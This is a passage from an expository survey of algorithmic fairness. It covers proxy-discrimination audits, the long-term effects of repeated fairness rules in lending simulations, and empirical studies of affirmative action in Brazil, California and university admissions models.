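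This suggests that the list relied little on proxies for race, but the copy explained only about 80% of the variation in the real scores, and the search would have missed any proxy in the rest. Low association figures can also look more reassuring than they are, since an association of 0.05 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.22.

For the other test, Yeom and colleagues built a deliberately naive model that predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 census and police variables. They measured race as the difference between the percentages of black and white residents in each community. The association with race was 0.48 for the crime rate and 0.65 for the model's predictions. The search found a 58-variable component with an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. No single variable had an association above 0.73, so an auditor who checked the inputs one at a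 time would have underestimated the problem. Treating any one variable as legitimate made little difference, because others could take its place.

Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's predictions. Other terms cancelled most of this variation. It is hard to say what harm such a component does when so little of its variation reaches the predictions.

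Yeom and colleagues' definition and Lindholm and colleagues' definition give opposite results in both insurance examples. Yeom and colleagues count the whole model as one of its components, so any average gap between groups is proxy use to some degree. The price based on age has an association with sex of about 0.2 and an influence of 1, so they would flag it unless somebody declared age a legitimate input. The flat price of 325 has no components that vary, so they would find no proxy use in it, even though it removes the discount for alarms. An auditor therefore has to choose a definition before choosing a search method.

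### Why neural networks are harder

A linear model has a separate term for each input, but a neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit combines signals from many others, so a concept such as race may not correspond to any single unit.

Even a tiny network shows the difficulty. Datta and colleagues' masked bank makes offers to interested applicants from white postcodes and uninterested ones from black postcodes. Give each applicant one point for a white postcode and one for high interest. One unit, U, outputs the total. Another, V, outputs the total minus one, or zero if that is negative. The bank makes an offer when

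1 − U + 2V

equals 1, and otherwise the result is 0. This reproduces the bank's decisions exactly, but neither unit stands for race. With the applicants split evenly by race and interest, U has a squared correlation of 0.5 with race and 0.5 with interest, so an auditor could call it a proxy for either.

A language model that screens CVs has far more units, and its inputs are words. It has no postcode column for an auditor to change and no experience column for somebody to declare legitimate. An auditor can instead look for a direction, a pattern of activity across many units that differs between groups, and remove it from the model's calculations. This kind of technique is called linear concept erasure. Lindholm and colleagues compare it to setting prices that satisfy statistical parity, and they argue that parity is not evidence for or against proxy discrimination.

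In the masked bank example, U is on average 1 higher for white applicants than for black ones, and V is 0.5 higher. An auditor could remove the direction of this difference from the two units so that their averages no longer differed by race. But the bank's formula subtracts U once and adds V twice, so the two changes cancel and every applicant gets the same decision as before. Removing the direction would close a gap in average scores, but the average scores were already equal here, and the bank still refuses the black applicants who want a loan.

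The auditor would have succeeded by intervening earlier, at the postcode, before the network mixed it with interest. In a large model, an auditor would have to find a layer where information about the group is still separate from everything else, and there may not be one.

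## What happens when fairness rules are applied repeatedly

Liu and colleagues showed that statistical parity can lower a disadvantaged group's average credit score, but they followed borrowers through only one round of loans. When a rule is applied repeatedly, it also affects how many people qualify in later rounds. In later models, the same rule can either close the gap between groups or widen it, depending largely on whether being selected makes people more or less likely to be qualified later.

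### The same rule can narrow or widen a gap

Suppose that a share q of a group is qualified this year and a lender selects a share s of the group. Next year's qualified share is

next q = 0.5q + c + k(s − 0.5)

Half of this year's share carries over to next year. The constant c stands for influences outside the lender's control, such as schools and family wealth, and equals 0.2 for the disadvantaged group A and 0.3 for group B. The number k is the effect of selection, which is positive if a loan helps people get ahead and negative if people stop trying once they have one.

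Without a fairness rule, the lender selects exactly the qualified people, so s = q. Under parity, we assume it selects both groups at their average rate, 50% here. The table starts with the groups settled without a rule, then introduces parity.

| Effect of selection (k) | Qualified before parity (A, B) | Gap before parity | After one round | After two rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
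| +0.2 | 33%, 67% | 33 points | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| −0.2 | 43%, 57% | 14 points | 17 | 19 | 20 |

Under parity, selection affects both groups equally. Without parity, it affects B more, so parity narrows the gap if selection helps people and widens it if selection makes them complacent. In both cases A ends up 20 points behind, because parity does not change the difference in c.

### Levelling down and levelling up

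Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, allow selection to have almost any effect. The state of their model is the qualified share of each group, and the institution can tell exactly who is qualified. The update rule is

next q = q × f₁ + (1 − q) × f₀

where f₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and f₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both chances depend on how many qualified and unqualified members of the group the institution selects. The functions are the same for both groups, which differ only in where they start.

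An institution can comply with parity in two ways. Suppose 40% of group A and 60% of group B are qualified. The institution can select 40% of each group and turn away a third of B's qualified members, which Mouzannar and colleagues call under-acceptance. Or it can select 60% of each group and accept a third of A's unqualified members, which they call over-acceptance.

The institution chooses whichever option is cheaper. If B makes up 70% of the population, over-acceptance is cheaper unless a bad selection costs more than 7/3 times what a good one earns. The bank in Liu and colleagues' model lent too much to a small minority for the same reason.

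The choice between under-acceptance and over-acceptance can decide where both groups end up. Suppose that 90% of qualified people stay qualified, and that an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.625 times the square of the group's selection rate, perhaps because successful neighbours encourage others to try. Without a fairness rule, the qualified share of a group falls towards zero if it starts below 20% and rises to 80% if it starts above 20%. The groups therefore move apart if A starts at 10% and B at 60%. Under-acceptance eventually leaves almost nobody in either group qualified, while over-acceptance brings both groups to 80%.

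The general theorems follow this pattern. If qualified people are always at least as likely to be qualified next time as unqualified people are, under-acceptance makes the groups equal from almost any starting point, but leaves them no better qualified than they would have been without the rule, and possibly worse. Over-acceptance may not make the groups equal, but if it does, the population is at least as well qualified as it would have been without the rule. If only the success of *qualified* neighbours encourages people in the example, A dwindles as before, and the institution ends up selecting 80% of a group in which almost nobody is qualified.

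Parity can also do harm where the groups would have become equal anyway. Under-acceptance then loses the institution money without changing the final result, and over-acceptance can stop group A from catching up. But over-acceptance can also recover its cost by producing more qualified people sooner. If a bad selection costs as much as a good one earns, and the gap closes at a steady rate, the institution gains money overall when parity makes the gap close more than twice as fast.

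### When the lender cannot see who is qualified

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, drop two of these assumptions. The lender sees only a score, and the groups may respond differently to the same decision. The state is again the qualified share of each group, and the update rule is

next q = q × [a₁T₁₁ + (1 − a₁)T₁₀] + (1 − q) × [a₀T₀₁ + (1 − a₀)T₀₀]

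Here a₁ and a₀ are the shares of qualified and unqualified people whom the lender selects. Each T is the chance that a person will be qualified next time. Its first subscript is 1 if the person is qualified now, and its second is 1 if the lender selects them.

In one of the paper's examples, scores average 5 for qualified people and −5 for unqualified people, with a standard deviation of 5. The groups are the same size, and the gain from selecting a qualified person equals the loss from selecting an unqualified one. The chances of being qualified next time are as follows.

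| | Qualified, selected | Qualified, refused | Unqualified, selected | Unqualified, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Group B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If half of each group is qualified at first, a profit-maximising lender selects 84% of the qualified people and 16% of the unqualified. After one round, 42% of group A and 63% of group B are qualified. Repeating the calculation until these shares stop changing gives the following results.

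| Rule | Qualified in A | Qualified in B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 26% | 78% |
| Equal true positive rates | 34% | 73% |
| Statistical parity | 41% | 68% |

Parity roughly halves the gap, partly by making B worse off. A lender that could set any threshold for each group could close the gap completely. Selecting everybody in A would raise its qualified share to 62.5%, and selecting nobody in B would lower B's to 44%, so the two shares could be made equal at any value in between. Zhang and colleagues prove that no thresholds can make the groups equal if the ranges of qualified shares they can reach do not overlap. Closing the gap would then require changing the transition chances, for example by supporting people after a refusal.

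In this example, selection always improves a person's chances, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. They prove that if scores mean the same in both groups but the groups respond differently, both fairness rules narrow the gap under this effect or leave it unchanged. Under the "lack of motivation" effect, where selection always reduces a person's chances, neither rule narrows the gap and both can widen it. They checked this with nine randomly drawn sets of transition chances for each effect. Parity narrowed the gap in all nine leg-up cases, in one case from 61 points to 36. It widened the gap in all nine lack-of-motivation cases, in one case from 18 points to 28.

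These theorems assume that the system has only one equilibrium. They also do not cover cases where selection affects qualified and unqualified people differently. Zhang and colleagues warn that small changes can reverse the result in such cases.

Two groups may respond identically to decisions but have biased scores, with unqualified members of A tending to score lower than unqualified members of B. In this case, if selection helps people and good selections are profitable enough, requiring equal true positive rates always narrows the gap, while parity may narrow it or put A ahead. In nine random examples, parity put A ahead five times, never by more than a tenth of a percentage point. However, if the groups would have become equal without any rule, either rule makes them unequal when scores relate to qualification differently in each group.

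Zhang and colleagues also started a simulation from the 2003 credit scores, in which 34% of black borrowers and 76% of white borrowers repaid. They assumed a leg-up effect and tried many sizes for it. Parity generally brought the groups' repayment rates together. Equal true positive rates sometimes widened the gap, when borrowers who would have repaid were unlikely to stay creditworthy after a refusal.

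Repeated decisions may never settle down. In a simulation based on the COMPAS data, people predicted to reoffend go to prison, which changes their chance of reoffending. Zhang and colleagues tried 125 sets of transition probabilities in which prison always reduced reoffending. In 29% of them, the reoffending rate kept rising and falling, because a high rate led to more imprisonment, which lowered the rate and in turn reduced imprisonment.

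### Equal in every year, unequal overall

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied repeated lending by simulating individual applicants. The model's state is the distribution of credit scores in each group. At each step an applicant arrives, the bank lends if the applicant's score is above a threshold, and repayment is random. Scores rise after repayment and fall after default, as in Liu and colleagues' model. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) rebuilt this simulation with seven possible scores, and the probability of repayment rises with the score from 0.3 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

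*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) reports that, in a simulation with a changing population, a bank that equalised true positive rates between groups at every step did not equalise them over the whole simulation. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data fails in the total. For example, suppose that in both groups the bank lends to half of the people who would repay in the first year's applicant pool, and to 80% of them in the second year's. The group with a larger share of its would-be repayers in the second year will then have a higher true positive rate overall.

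| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, year 1 | 80, of whom 40 get loans | 20, of whom 10 get loans |
| Would repay, year 2 | 20, of whom 16 get loans | 80, of whom 64 get loans |
| Both years | 56% get loans | 74% get loans |

This bank would pass an audit that checked each year separately but fail one that pooled the records. Both audits would be arithmetically correct, so someone has to decide which period matters. That question doesn't arise when a test is applied at a single moment.

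The people who apply may change too. Dankloff and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, observe that most long-term studies track only applicants' qualifications, and they build a simulation that includes social influence. Changes in who applies can greatly affect the result of a group test. If a bank approves 20 of 100 applicants from group A, and 60 of the rejected people stop applying, then approving 20 of the remaining 40 next year raises the selection rate from 20% to 50% without any increase in the number of loans.

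### When a fairer rule pays off later

A lender normally chooses its policy using records of past applicants. In performative prediction, the lender instead evaluates a policy θ by its average loss over D(θ), the population that the policy produces. In "The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness", Valdrighi and colleagues use this approach to study whether a bank that gives little weight to fairness will be worse off when its borrowers return.

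They begin with policies that are efficient on past data, meaning the bank could not make any of them fairer without losing money. They then apply each policy again after borrowers' scores have changed. One policy dominates another if it is now at least as good for both the bank and the worse-off group, and better for at least one of them.

The main theorem concerns applicants at the bank's break-even point. If accepting them leaves them more valuable to the bank in the next round than refusing them would, then some fairer policy dominates every policy whose weight on fairness is below a certain level. For a bank that loses L on a default, earns something on a repaid loan and gains nothing from a refusal, the extra value in the next round is

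L × (ρ⁺ − ρ*)

where ρ* is the break-even chance of repayment and ρ⁺ is the applicant's chance after repaying one loan. A bank that loses 5 on a default and earns 1 on a repaid loan breaks even at 5/6. If repaying once raises a borrower's chance to 0.9, accepting an applicant at the break-even point is worth about 0.33 to the bank in the next round.

The theorem defines fairness as a lower refusal rate for the disadvantaged group, or fewer refusals of people who would repay. If the aim is to equalise the groups instead, the theorem also requires the bank's gains on the disadvantaged group to exceed its losses on the advantaged one. A further condition rules out helping the disadvantaged group so much that it overtakes the advantaged one.

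Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants drawn from the 2003 credit data and varied how much repaying a loan raised an applicant's score. When repayment raised scores more, the bank could put more weight on fairness without regret.

| Points gained for repaying | Points lost for defaulting | Weight below which a fairer policy dominates | Score threshold for black applicants at that weight |
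|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 150 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 150 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The profit-maximising threshold was about 655 in each case. These results leave out first-round losses, which can determine whether the bank makes a profit overall. An applicant with a 0.8 chance of repaying costs the bank 0.2 on average on the first loan. If repaying raises the chance to 0.9, the second loan brings in 0.32 on average, so the bank makes a profit over the two rounds. But an applicant with a 0.7 chance costs the bank 0.8 on the first loan, and a second loan can bring in at most 0.7 on average, even if everyone who repaid once were certain to repay again. The bank would need further rounds to recover its money, and Valdrighi and colleagues leave those to future work.

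### Constraining the outcome itself

If equalising today's decisions has unpredictable effects, a designer can constrain the later outcome instead. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes "qualification gain parity", which requires the average expected improvement in qualification over time to be the same in each group. An initial gap can still persist, since two groups that both gain ten points stay as far apart as before.

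A policy with a long-term fairness goal can still make unfair decisions. In *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated bank tried to maximise profit while making groups' credit scores more alike. The long-term goal alone did not guarantee equal true positive rates along the way, and adding traditional fairness constraints to a long-term objective did not necessarily make the scores alike. The paper's algorithm treated equal true positive rates and similar credit scores as separate goals and reached a compromise between them and profit.

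A bank that sees repayment only from people it approved cannot measure its true positive rate, because everyone in its records who repaid got a loan. The measured rate is 100% in both groups, whatever the bank does. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a method for learning under this limitation. In simulated lending with credit scores from 1 to 10, it was as fair as a baseline method that was given everyone's true outcome, and it earned more.

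All these methods learn by interacting with a simulation or a model of the population. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, by Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), uses past records instead. Its algorithm, ELF, requires each person's features, protected attribute and true label, along with the previous model's prediction and the probability that the model would make it. It also requires a measure of how the person fared afterwards, such as a borrower's savings rate two years later.

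ELF estimates what a new model would have done by reweighting these records. Suppose the old model approved one type of applicant 20% of the time and the new one would approve them 60% of the time. Each approved applicant then counts three times as much (0.6/0.2), and each refused applicant counts half as much (0.4/0.8). If approved applicants later saved 10% of their income and refused ones saved 6%, the weighted average is 8.4%, which is what the new model would produce. This works only if the old model had some chance of making every decision the new one might make.

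The algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate how bad the delayed outcome could plausibly be. It returns the candidate only if this pessimistic estimate meets the target, for example that group A's average savings do not fall. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". This can happen when there is too little data, when the targets conflict, or when the effect of the model's predictions is too small to distinguish from noise.

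The user sets δ, a limit on the chance that the algorithm returns an unfair model. The limit applies across all runs, including those that return nothing. If δ is 10% and the algorithm returns a model in only 15% of runs, it could return an unfair model in 10% of runs and still meet the guarantee. Two-thirds of the models it returned would then be unfair, so users also need to know how often it returns a model. One version of the test is only approximate because it assumes that averages follow a normal distribution.

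Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care, predicting whether they would have a full-time job after leaving. They set two requirements, that neither black nor white youth fare worse on average than under the previous model, with δ at 10% for each group. In 500 trials at each sample size, ELF never returned an unfair model, while methods that enforced ordinary group tests always violated at least one requirement. With 1,000 records, ELF was 83% accurate and the other methods were over 90% accurate, but the difference shrank as the data grew. ELF returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records, and found a solution 91% of the time with 4,096.

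Weber and colleagues used real records but generated the delayed outcome with a formula. In the main experiment, it was 0.9 times the model's prediction plus some random variation. A prediction of "employed" therefore always improved a person's later outcome, and a new model could meet the target by predicting employment at least as often as the old one did for each race. The other methods were not designed to do this. The experiment shows that ELF's statistical test works, but it provides little evidence about how predictions affect young people leaving care.

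ELF also assumes that the world has not changed since the data were collected. If an outcome is measured ten years after a decision, the same decision may have a different effect by then.

### How much rests on simulation

Nearly all the evidence on repeated fairness rules comes from mathematical models and simulations. Zhang and colleagues started from real credit scores and criminal records but simulated everything afterwards because they had no suitable data. They say the transition probabilities in their model are extremely hard to measure in practice. According to VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions*, the team behind D'Amour and colleagues' software cautions that policies that do best in its simulations won't necessarily do best in the real world.

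*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) comes closer to real decisions by illustrating its model with mortgage applications that US lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and with loan data from Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. Records like these can show whom lenders approved and which borrowers fell behind on payments. The paper still uses simulation to compare policies, because the records cannot show how the same people would have fared under a different rule.

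## What has happened where affirmative action was introduced or withdrawn

Universities have adopted and abandoned affirmative action at known dates, and economists have followed the applicants into their careers. These studies give some evidence of how students and employers respond, whereas the simulations of repeated lending relied on assumptions about people's responses. Economists had also modelled these responses long before computer scientists took up the subject. In the older models, people decide whether to acquire skills based on how they expect employers to treat them. Kannan and colleagues' admissions model does not include this decision.

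### A belief that makes itself true

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, ask whether a quota can make itself unnecessary. Their model has two groups of workers, B and W, who are identical apart from the label. Everyone wants the better of two jobs, but only trained workers can do it well, and training costs some people more than others. Employers cannot see who has trained. They see a worker's group and a noisy signal, such as a test result or an interview. An employer who believes that a share π of a group has trained promotes a worker if

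gain from a trained worker / loss from an untrained one ≥ [(1 − π)/π] × φ

where φ is how many times likelier the signal is to come from an untrained worker than from a trained one. A low opinion of a group therefore leads to a stricter standard. Workers train if the cost is less than

value of promotion × (chance of promotion if trained − chance if untrained)

In equilibrium, the employers' belief leads them to set a standard that makes exactly the expected share of workers train.

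Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test that workers can pass, fail or leave unclear. Suppose, for example, that trained workers pass 40% of the time, untrained workers fail 70% of the time, and all other results are unclear. Workers' training costs are spread evenly between zero and the value of promotion to the worker. An employer gains 1 by promoting a trained worker and loses 2 by promoting an untrained one, so it promotes only workers it thinks are at least two-thirds likely to be trained.

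| | Group W | Group B | Group B under a quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that earn promotion | Pass or unclear | Pass | Pass, unclear and 4 in 7 fails |
| Chance of promotion if trained | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Chance of promotion if untrained | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Share who train | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Trained workers among unclear results | 82% | 57% | 46% |
| Share promoted | 79% | 16% | 79% |

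In the first two columns, employers correctly believe that W workers are more likely to have trained, but this is true only because employers treat the groups differently. An employer who understood this couldn't change it alone, because workers train before they know who will employ them.

Foster and Vohra (1992), in *An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action*, had used a similar model to argue for intervention. Their workers also differ only in their labels, and the equilibrium in which employers discriminate is Pareto inferior to one in which they don't, so moving to the second would help some people and hurt nobody. In the example, an employer earns an average of 0.52 from each W worker and only 0.16 from each B worker, so employers would also gain if B workers trained as often as W workers.

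However, a quota does not necessarily lead to the better equilibrium. Suppose B workers are 10% of the workforce and the law requires equal promotion rates. Employers would lose more by turning away good W workers than by promoting weak B workers, so they raise the B promotion rate to 79%. At first this means promoting half of the B workers who fail the test. An untrained B worker then has a 65% chance of promotion and training adds only 35 percentage points, so the share of B workers who train falls from 40% to 35%. Employers now have to promote even more of those who fail, and the share who train eventually settles at 30%. The groups have equal promotion rates, but employers correctly believe that fewer B workers are trained than before the quota. Coate and Loury say that such employers "patronize" the group.

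The same quota is also compatible with 70% of both groups training, and in that case the government could repeal it without changing anything. Coate and Loury prove that a quota must eliminate the stereotype if a stricter standard always means fewer promotions, even after workers have adjusted their training, because equal promotion rates then require equal standards. As a rough guide, a stricter standard has this effect when the signal is weak evidence of who has trained, or when training would cost the average worker more than the best possible incentive is worth. Neither condition holds in the example, where only untrained workers fail and the best incentive is worth more than the average cost of training.

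Requiring employers to use one standard for both groups would also work, but a regulator rarely sees everything an employer sees. Coate and Loury think rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable. In the example, a bonus for promoted B workers worth 30% of the value of promotion would raise the share who train to 52%. Employers would then be confident enough in B workers to promote those with unclear results, and after the bonus ended, the share who train would settle at 70%.

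In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) induced statistical discrimination in a simple laboratory labour market, then paid firms subsidies for hiring from the group that suffered it. Subsidies of different sizes and durations had nearly the same effect and practically eliminated discrimination. Unlike a quota, a subsidy lets a firm turn away a worker it expects to lose money on.

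### Parity only at the entrance

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, propose requiring statistical parity only in a temporary labour market, where workers start their careers. Firms then fill permanent jobs without that requirement, using each worker's record of good and bad results. A worker hired into the temporary market without skills still has to build a good record, so this should do less to weaken the incentive to train than a quota on permanent jobs would.

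The proposal relies on group reputation, the share of a group's members who have recently produced good results. Hu and Chen assume that a better reputation makes training cheaper for the next generation, perhaps through better access to resources. As the disadvantaged group's reputation improves, more of its members train, and eventually firms hire equally from both groups without the rule. Under some market conditions, this outcome is Pareto superior to the outcomes of both group-blind hiring and statistical discrimination. Liu and colleagues compare the proposal to Foster and Vohra's argument.

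Hu and Chen also use the model to criticise individual fairness. A firm that judges candidates only by their training treats similar candidates similarly, but if training costs one group more, fewer of its members will train and the gap between the groups will persist. They acknowledge that Dwork and colleagues' metric could take group membership into account, but object that even a flexible metric does not capture how hiring standards affect people's decisions to train.

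### A 45% quota in Rio de Janeiro

In 2004, Rio de Janeiro State University (UERJ), one of the most prestigious universities in Brazil, began reserving 45% of the places in each programme for low-income applicants, mainly those who were Black or had attended public schools. *The direct and spillover effects of large-scale affirmative action* (Machado, Reyes and Riehl, 2023) linked applicants from before and after the change to national employment records up to 2019.

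A comparison of applicants just above and just below the cutoffs for reserved places in 24 programmes at Rio de Janeiro State University (UERJ) measured the effect on the students the policy was meant to help. Attending UERJ raised hourly wages by about 14% six to nine years after application, but the estimated gain after ten to thirteen years was about 2% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The last students to get reserved places had scored 1.5 standard deviations below the last students admitted through the general track, but 64% of them graduated within nine years, compared with 68% in the general track.

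Attending UERJ helped students get jobs at firms that employed other graduates of their programme. These firms paid much more than others, and Machado and colleagues calculate that access to them could explain nearly half of the early wage gain. About 48% of applicants who narrowly missed a place worked at such a firm, and attending raised the chance by 14 percentage points. The gain did not come from extra degrees, because most applicants who narrowly missed a place earned a degree elsewhere.

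The policy also affected students who would have been admitted without it. Students with reserved places made up 45% of the class in law and medicine, but only 10–20% in some less popular programmes. Machado and colleagues compared how the earnings of top students changed in the two kinds of programme. A rise of 19 percentage points in the share of classmates with reserved places reduced top students' hourly wages by 14% (though their estimate of −0.132 on a logarithmic scale is closer to a 12% fall), and the loss was about as large ten to thirteen years after application. Top students who were Black or indigenous also earned less, although there were only about 1,600 of them and the estimate is imprecise.

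This comparison assumes that wages in the two kinds of programme would otherwise have changed in parallel. Brazil's recession in the mid-2010s could have made them diverge, but the result was similar when Machado and colleagues used only data from earlier years. They also compared programmes within the same broad field.

Part of the fall in wages seems to come from students learning less. White students from private schools, who could not get reserved places, answered 2.2 percentage points fewer questions correctly on a national exit exam than similar students at public universities without affirmative action. Machado and colleagues estimate that this could explain 32% of the fall in wages. Weaker job networks could explain another 10–17%, and changes in who enrolled about 25%, though the enrollment changes were not statistically significant. About a third remains unexplained.

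Employers' inferences may explain some of that third. They may also explain some of the network effect, if firms stopped recruiting at UERJ because they expected less of its graduates. Machado and colleagues also suggest that employers may have become more suspicious of minority graduates, as in Coate and Loury's model, but they had no direct evidence of what employers believed, so they could not confirm this.

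The results fit poorly with Kannan and colleagues' model, in which employers value a group's graduates more if the group faced a higher cutoff. Reserving places raised the cutoff for general applicants, but even the best of them earned less. This suggests that classmates affect what students learn and whom they know, or that employers judge a university's graduates partly as one group.

### California after Proposition 209

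Proposition 209 ended race-based affirmative action at California's public universities in 1998. *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) studied every Californian who applied to the University of California as a freshman between 1994 and 2002. It measured how outcomes changed for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants, relative to white and Asian applicants with similar academic records.

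Before the ban on preferences, minority applicants to Berkeley in 1994–95 with grades and test scores in a middle range were 80 percentage points more likely to get in than others with the same record. After the ban, minority applicants became 7.6 percentage points less likely to enrol at the three most selective campuses. Many enrolled at less selective ones instead, where they displaced minority applicants with weaker records.

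Bleemer's results contradict the "mismatch hypothesis", according to which these students should have benefited from studying alongside people with similar preparation. Among the quarter of minority applicants with the weakest records, the share who earned a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 percentage points, though the fall across all minority applicants was too small to distinguish from zero. The share with a science or engineering degree fell by 1.0 points, and the share with a graduate degree by 1.3.

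After the ban, minority applicants' average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 were about 5% lower. Many of these applicants enrolled where they would have anyway, so the effect on those who enrolled elsewhere because of the ban was probably much larger. The fall came from Hispanic applicants. Bleemer found no sign of a fall among Black applicants, but there were fewer of them and the estimate is less certain.

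The wage result is less certain than the enrolment result. Minority applicants' relative wages were already declining before 1998, and the estimate depends on assumptions about that trend. When Bleemer ranked each applicant among Californian graduates of the same ethnicity, the trend disappeared and a fall of about one percentile remained. The wage data also cover only jobs in California, and up to a fifth of each estimate could reflect gains by white and Asian applicants rather than losses by minority applicants.

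The ban also discouraged people from applying. The university received about 250 fewer applications a year from Black students and 900 fewer from Hispanic students, and nearly 80% of the students who were deterred would probably have got into at least one campus. Kannan and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because it treats the applicant pool as fixed.

Like the Brazilian study, Bleemer's does not isolate what employers believed. A ban might improve employers' opinion of minority graduates from Berkeley, who now have to meet the same standard as everyone else. His averages could hide this effect because they include every applicant, wherever they enrolled. Fewer students also finished their degrees, which employers' beliefs cannot easily explain. This drop is evidence that a selective college does more than certify ability.

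Bleemer argues that affirmative action made better use of university places. White and Asian applicants who narrowly missed getting into Berkeley did about as well as those who narrowly got in, so losing a place seemed to do them little harm, though his estimates don't rule out a larger effect. Machado and colleagues object that this reasoning covers only students who gain or lose a place and depends on everyone else's education staying the same. At UERJ, students whose places were never in doubt had large losses. But the policy there was much bigger than affirmative action at many US universities, so the finding may not apply to them.

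Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium implies that minority students might prepare harder after a ban, while supporters of affirmative action fear that they would give up. *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (2025) cites research that found little evidence that the academic gap before college widened after bans. The paper interprets this as a sign that affirmative action motivates students, but in that case the gap should have widened.

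### Keeping diversity without using race

According to *Quotas for scholarship recipients*, many studies find that state bans on affirmative action reduced minority students' share of places at elite universities, with little or no effect on their total enrolment. Universities then tried to admit more minority students by using information that predicts race, but this made up for only part of the loss.

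A preference based on poverty is also a weak substitute for one based on race. In *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System*, Xiang and Rubin (2015) used data on US law students from the 1990s to simulate giving students from poor families the advantage that Black students had received. In the simulation, the number of Black students in the top law schools fell sharply, but their academic outcomes hardly changed, which is further evidence against the mismatch hypothesis.

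A university that cannot use race in admissions but still wants more minority students has a reason to use proxies for race. Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, studied the University of California, Los Angeles, which was under such a ban when it redesigned its admissions in 2006 after protests over its low Black enrolment. Within each racial group, its decisions shifted towards applicants with characteristics typical of minority applicants.

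### Admissions rankings trained with and without race

Some universities now use machine learning to decide which applications to read first. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) trained a model on a selective US institution's past admissions decisions. The model outperformed a rule based on SAT scores and matched the demographic make-up of the last class admitted.

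After the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of removing race from a model that ranks applicants. The study used 59,833 applications to an engineering-focused US university. The model learned from three years of admissions decisions and then ranked the 15,540 applicants of the fourth year. The table describes the top fifth of that ranking, whose applications the university would read first.

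| Top fifth of applicants | Model with race | Model without race |
|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities | 53% | 20% |
| Low-income applicants | 31% | 26% |
| First in their family to attend college | 27% | 26% |
| Average test percentile, where submitted | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| Actually admitted or waitlisted | 47% | 49% |

The gain of 0.8 percentiles is roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. When the researchers also removed sex, family background and other characteristics that applicants can't control, the minority share fell to 15% and the low-income share to 16%.

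Minorities made up 16% of all applicants, so these figures imply that the model with race put about 65% of minority applicants in the top fifth, compared with 11% of the others. Without race, the rates were about 25% and 19%. The ranking without race was therefore closer to statistical parity among applicants, even though its top fifth was much less diverse.

The model with race was trained on decisions made when the university could consider race, and 51% of the students it admitted in the fourth year belonged to minorities. The drop from 53% to 20% mainly shows how much of that preference a model can reproduce without data on applicants' race. It is weak evidence of who would do best at university, because the researchers measured merit only by test scores and the university's own decisions. Average scores were also so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise.

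Lee, Harvey and colleagues also retrained each model 1,000 times on random resamples of the data. When the models used race, only 9% of applicants were in the top fifth almost every time, and 31% moved in and out of it depending on the sample. Without race, the figures were 5% and 42%. Retraining can therefore leave a ranking's average quality much the same while chance determines which individuals benefit.

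*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) offers a better test of merit, because its models predict how students will perform in college. It compares a model that uses race with one that ignores it, and selects the applicants with the highest predictions within each racial group. At any given level of academic performance for the class, a college can admit substantially more Black students with the model that uses race, because the other model ranks Black applicants in the wrong order, a mistake that Dwork and colleagues' recruiter also makes.

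Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, compared three ways for a university to favour disadvantaged applicants: changing the weights on different exams, adding bonus points, and setting a quota. Each policy aims to maximise

average performance of admitted students − λ × gap in selection rates

where λ is how much performance the university will give up to reduce the gap. Using data on thousands of applicants to a top university, they found that simple policies could admit more disadvantaged students without significantly lowering the quality of the class. But the university had records of performance only for students it had admitted, so the researchers had to predict how the newly admitted students would do.

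## Whether a gap between groups is itself evidence of discrimination

Removing race from one university's admissions model cut the minority share of its top-ranked applicants from 53% to 20%. Whether 20% is too low depends on how well grades and test scores measure ability in each group, which cannot be determined from the university's records. The lower share may be what equal treatment produces if they measure ability equally well in every group, but if they understate minority applicants' ability, a model that relies on them will understate it too.

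### What people are like, what we measure and what we decide

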